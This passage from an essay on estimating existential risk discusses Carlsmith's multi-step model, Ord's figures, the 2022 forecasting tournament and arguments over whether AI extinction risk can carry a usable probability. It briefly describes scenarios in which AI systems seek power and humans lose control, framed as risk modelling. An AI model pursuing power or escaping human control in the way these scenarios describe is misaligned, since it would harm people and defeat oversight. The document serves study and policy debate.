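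The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk, which Hadshar summarises, has more steps and fewer measurements, and each percentage in it is his own judgement. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that people will be able to build highly capable AI systems that plan strategically by 2070, and then an 80% chance that they will have strong incentives to use them. Given both, he puts a 40% chance on safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and then 65% on some of the unsafe systems seeking power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the four gives 13.5%, and further steps from that damage to an existential catastrophe reduce the estimate to about 5%.

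A single percentage also hides how uncertain each step is. Suppose a model multiplies the chances of three steps, and each chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But half of the possible combinations give less than 1%, and only one in eight gives more than 10%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, carried this kind of uncertainty through a model of AI catastrophe and got a best estimate of about 1.6%, arguing that averages mislead. An estimate like that fairly describes the typical case, but someone who can't tell which combination is the real one faces the average risk, 12.5% in this example, because the few dangerous combinations count too.

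Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give any probability in their 2026 analysis of AI. Instead, they trace a sequence in which a hazardous use or failure of AI has serious effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and survival or recovery then fails. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, an AI system's high exam scores are no evidence that people would be unable to contain it.

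They also reject a single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and other factors, because the factors matter differently in each case. A person who deliberately misuses AI can do great harm with a system that has little autonomy. Permanent loss of human control might happen gradually through delegation, without any disaster, so it needs a different sequence from extinction.

Multiplying failure probabilities can also understate the risk when safeguards share a weakness. If six safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all six fail one time in a million. But if a shared cause, such as a power failure, disables all six one time in a hundred, the risk is about 1 in 100.

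### Ord's figures

Ord's one-in-six estimate for the next century combines a natural risk taken from base rates with much larger human-made risks, which have no comparable record and are estimated by judgement. The natural risk, 1 in 10,000, is based on how long humanity has survived, how long other species lasted and how often particular hazards occur. Ord puts nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and AI at 1 in 10, and assigns most of the rest to other or unforeseen technologies. The AI estimate starts from a roughly even chance that AI will outperform people at almost every task within the century, so 1 in 10 implies a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if it does.

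The base rates therefore hardly affect the total. If the natural risk were ten times as high, the total would rise from 16.67% to about 16.75%. Raising the AI estimate from 10% to 11% would change the total more.

In a 2024 lecture, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book appeared and that the risk from nuclear war had risen.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument could bring such judgements closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts. From June to October 2022, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

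The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1%, and the experts' was 6%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

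| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 16.67% | 1% |

Ord's broader definition and longer period explain part of the gap, but they can't explain a 330-fold difference on engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' figure for natural causes other than disease is equivalent to 1 in 18,000 per century, between Ord's 1 in 10,000 and the 1 in 25,000 from the middle fossil rate.

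*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that, even where there were records to use, participants disagreed about the base rates for most questions and which period to take them from. For natural disease, most forecasters started from a base rate and lowered it because of modern medicine. On AI, the teams argued mainly about whether advanced systems would arrive in time and how they could kill everyone, including people in remote places.

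By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI did win gold by then. Participants' accuracy on the scored questions did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-term risk.

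In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found the same error in a wider set of predictions. Almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all.

The superforecasters' errors don't show that they are also wrong about extinction, because an extinction forecast depends on what powerful AI will do as well as how soon it will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Agreement about the speed of AI would thus narrow the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives, which the scored questions don't test.

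### Whether AI extinction risk can have a usable probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability by past cases, a tested theory or a record of good judgement, and they think none of these works for AI extinction. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and fatal accidents are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and no theory of technology and politics is as reliable as the physics of asteroids. They regard the estimates as guesses, which vary widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave a risk of 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

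Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good forecasting record doesn't help establish that someone's estimates of rare risks are accurate. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another also knows them but never gives a probability below 1%, and so exaggerates every risk below that. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and even then the difference in score is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the two forecast separate sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which is better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

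They chose a hard case. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them alike, and under the first rule about 100,000 questions would be enough, which is still hundreds of times as many as the tournament asked. The 2025 scores also support their point that success on ordinary questions doesn't show whom to trust about extinction. But the superforecasters and experts were equally accurate, which weakens another of their claims, that anyone who uses these numbers should prefer the superforecasters'.

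Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful for policy. Hickman argues that they let people hold forecasters to account for their predictions about AI progress, and that they complement scenario planning. That is a good argument for forecasting AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but nobody can check an extinction forecast in time to hold its author to account.

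The stronger reply is that a decision implies an estimate even if nobody states one. Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction this century by a tenth, and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. The programme is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 80,000. A government that turns it down is acting as if the risk were lower or the programme wouldn't work.

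Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of calculation dangerous because, with billions of lives at stake, even a made-up 1% risk would justify drastic measures such as halting AI development. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The programme in the example could pass their test if it had other benefits, such as better defences against ordinary epidemics.

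In a comment on the essay in the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objects that if existential risk is impossible to estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restricting AI would probably increase it, as they claim. Englander would require policies to do well whether the risk is low or high.

Another commenter doubts that the probability is well defined. For an asteroid, we can calculate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because the companies that make it also work to keep it under control as part of making a usable product. A forecast of 3% might therefore assume a lot of safety work or very little, and a government needs to know which to estimate how much its own measures would reduce the risk.

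In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but argues that policymakers needn't ask for it as a probability. Lohn proposes other ways to describe the uncertainty.
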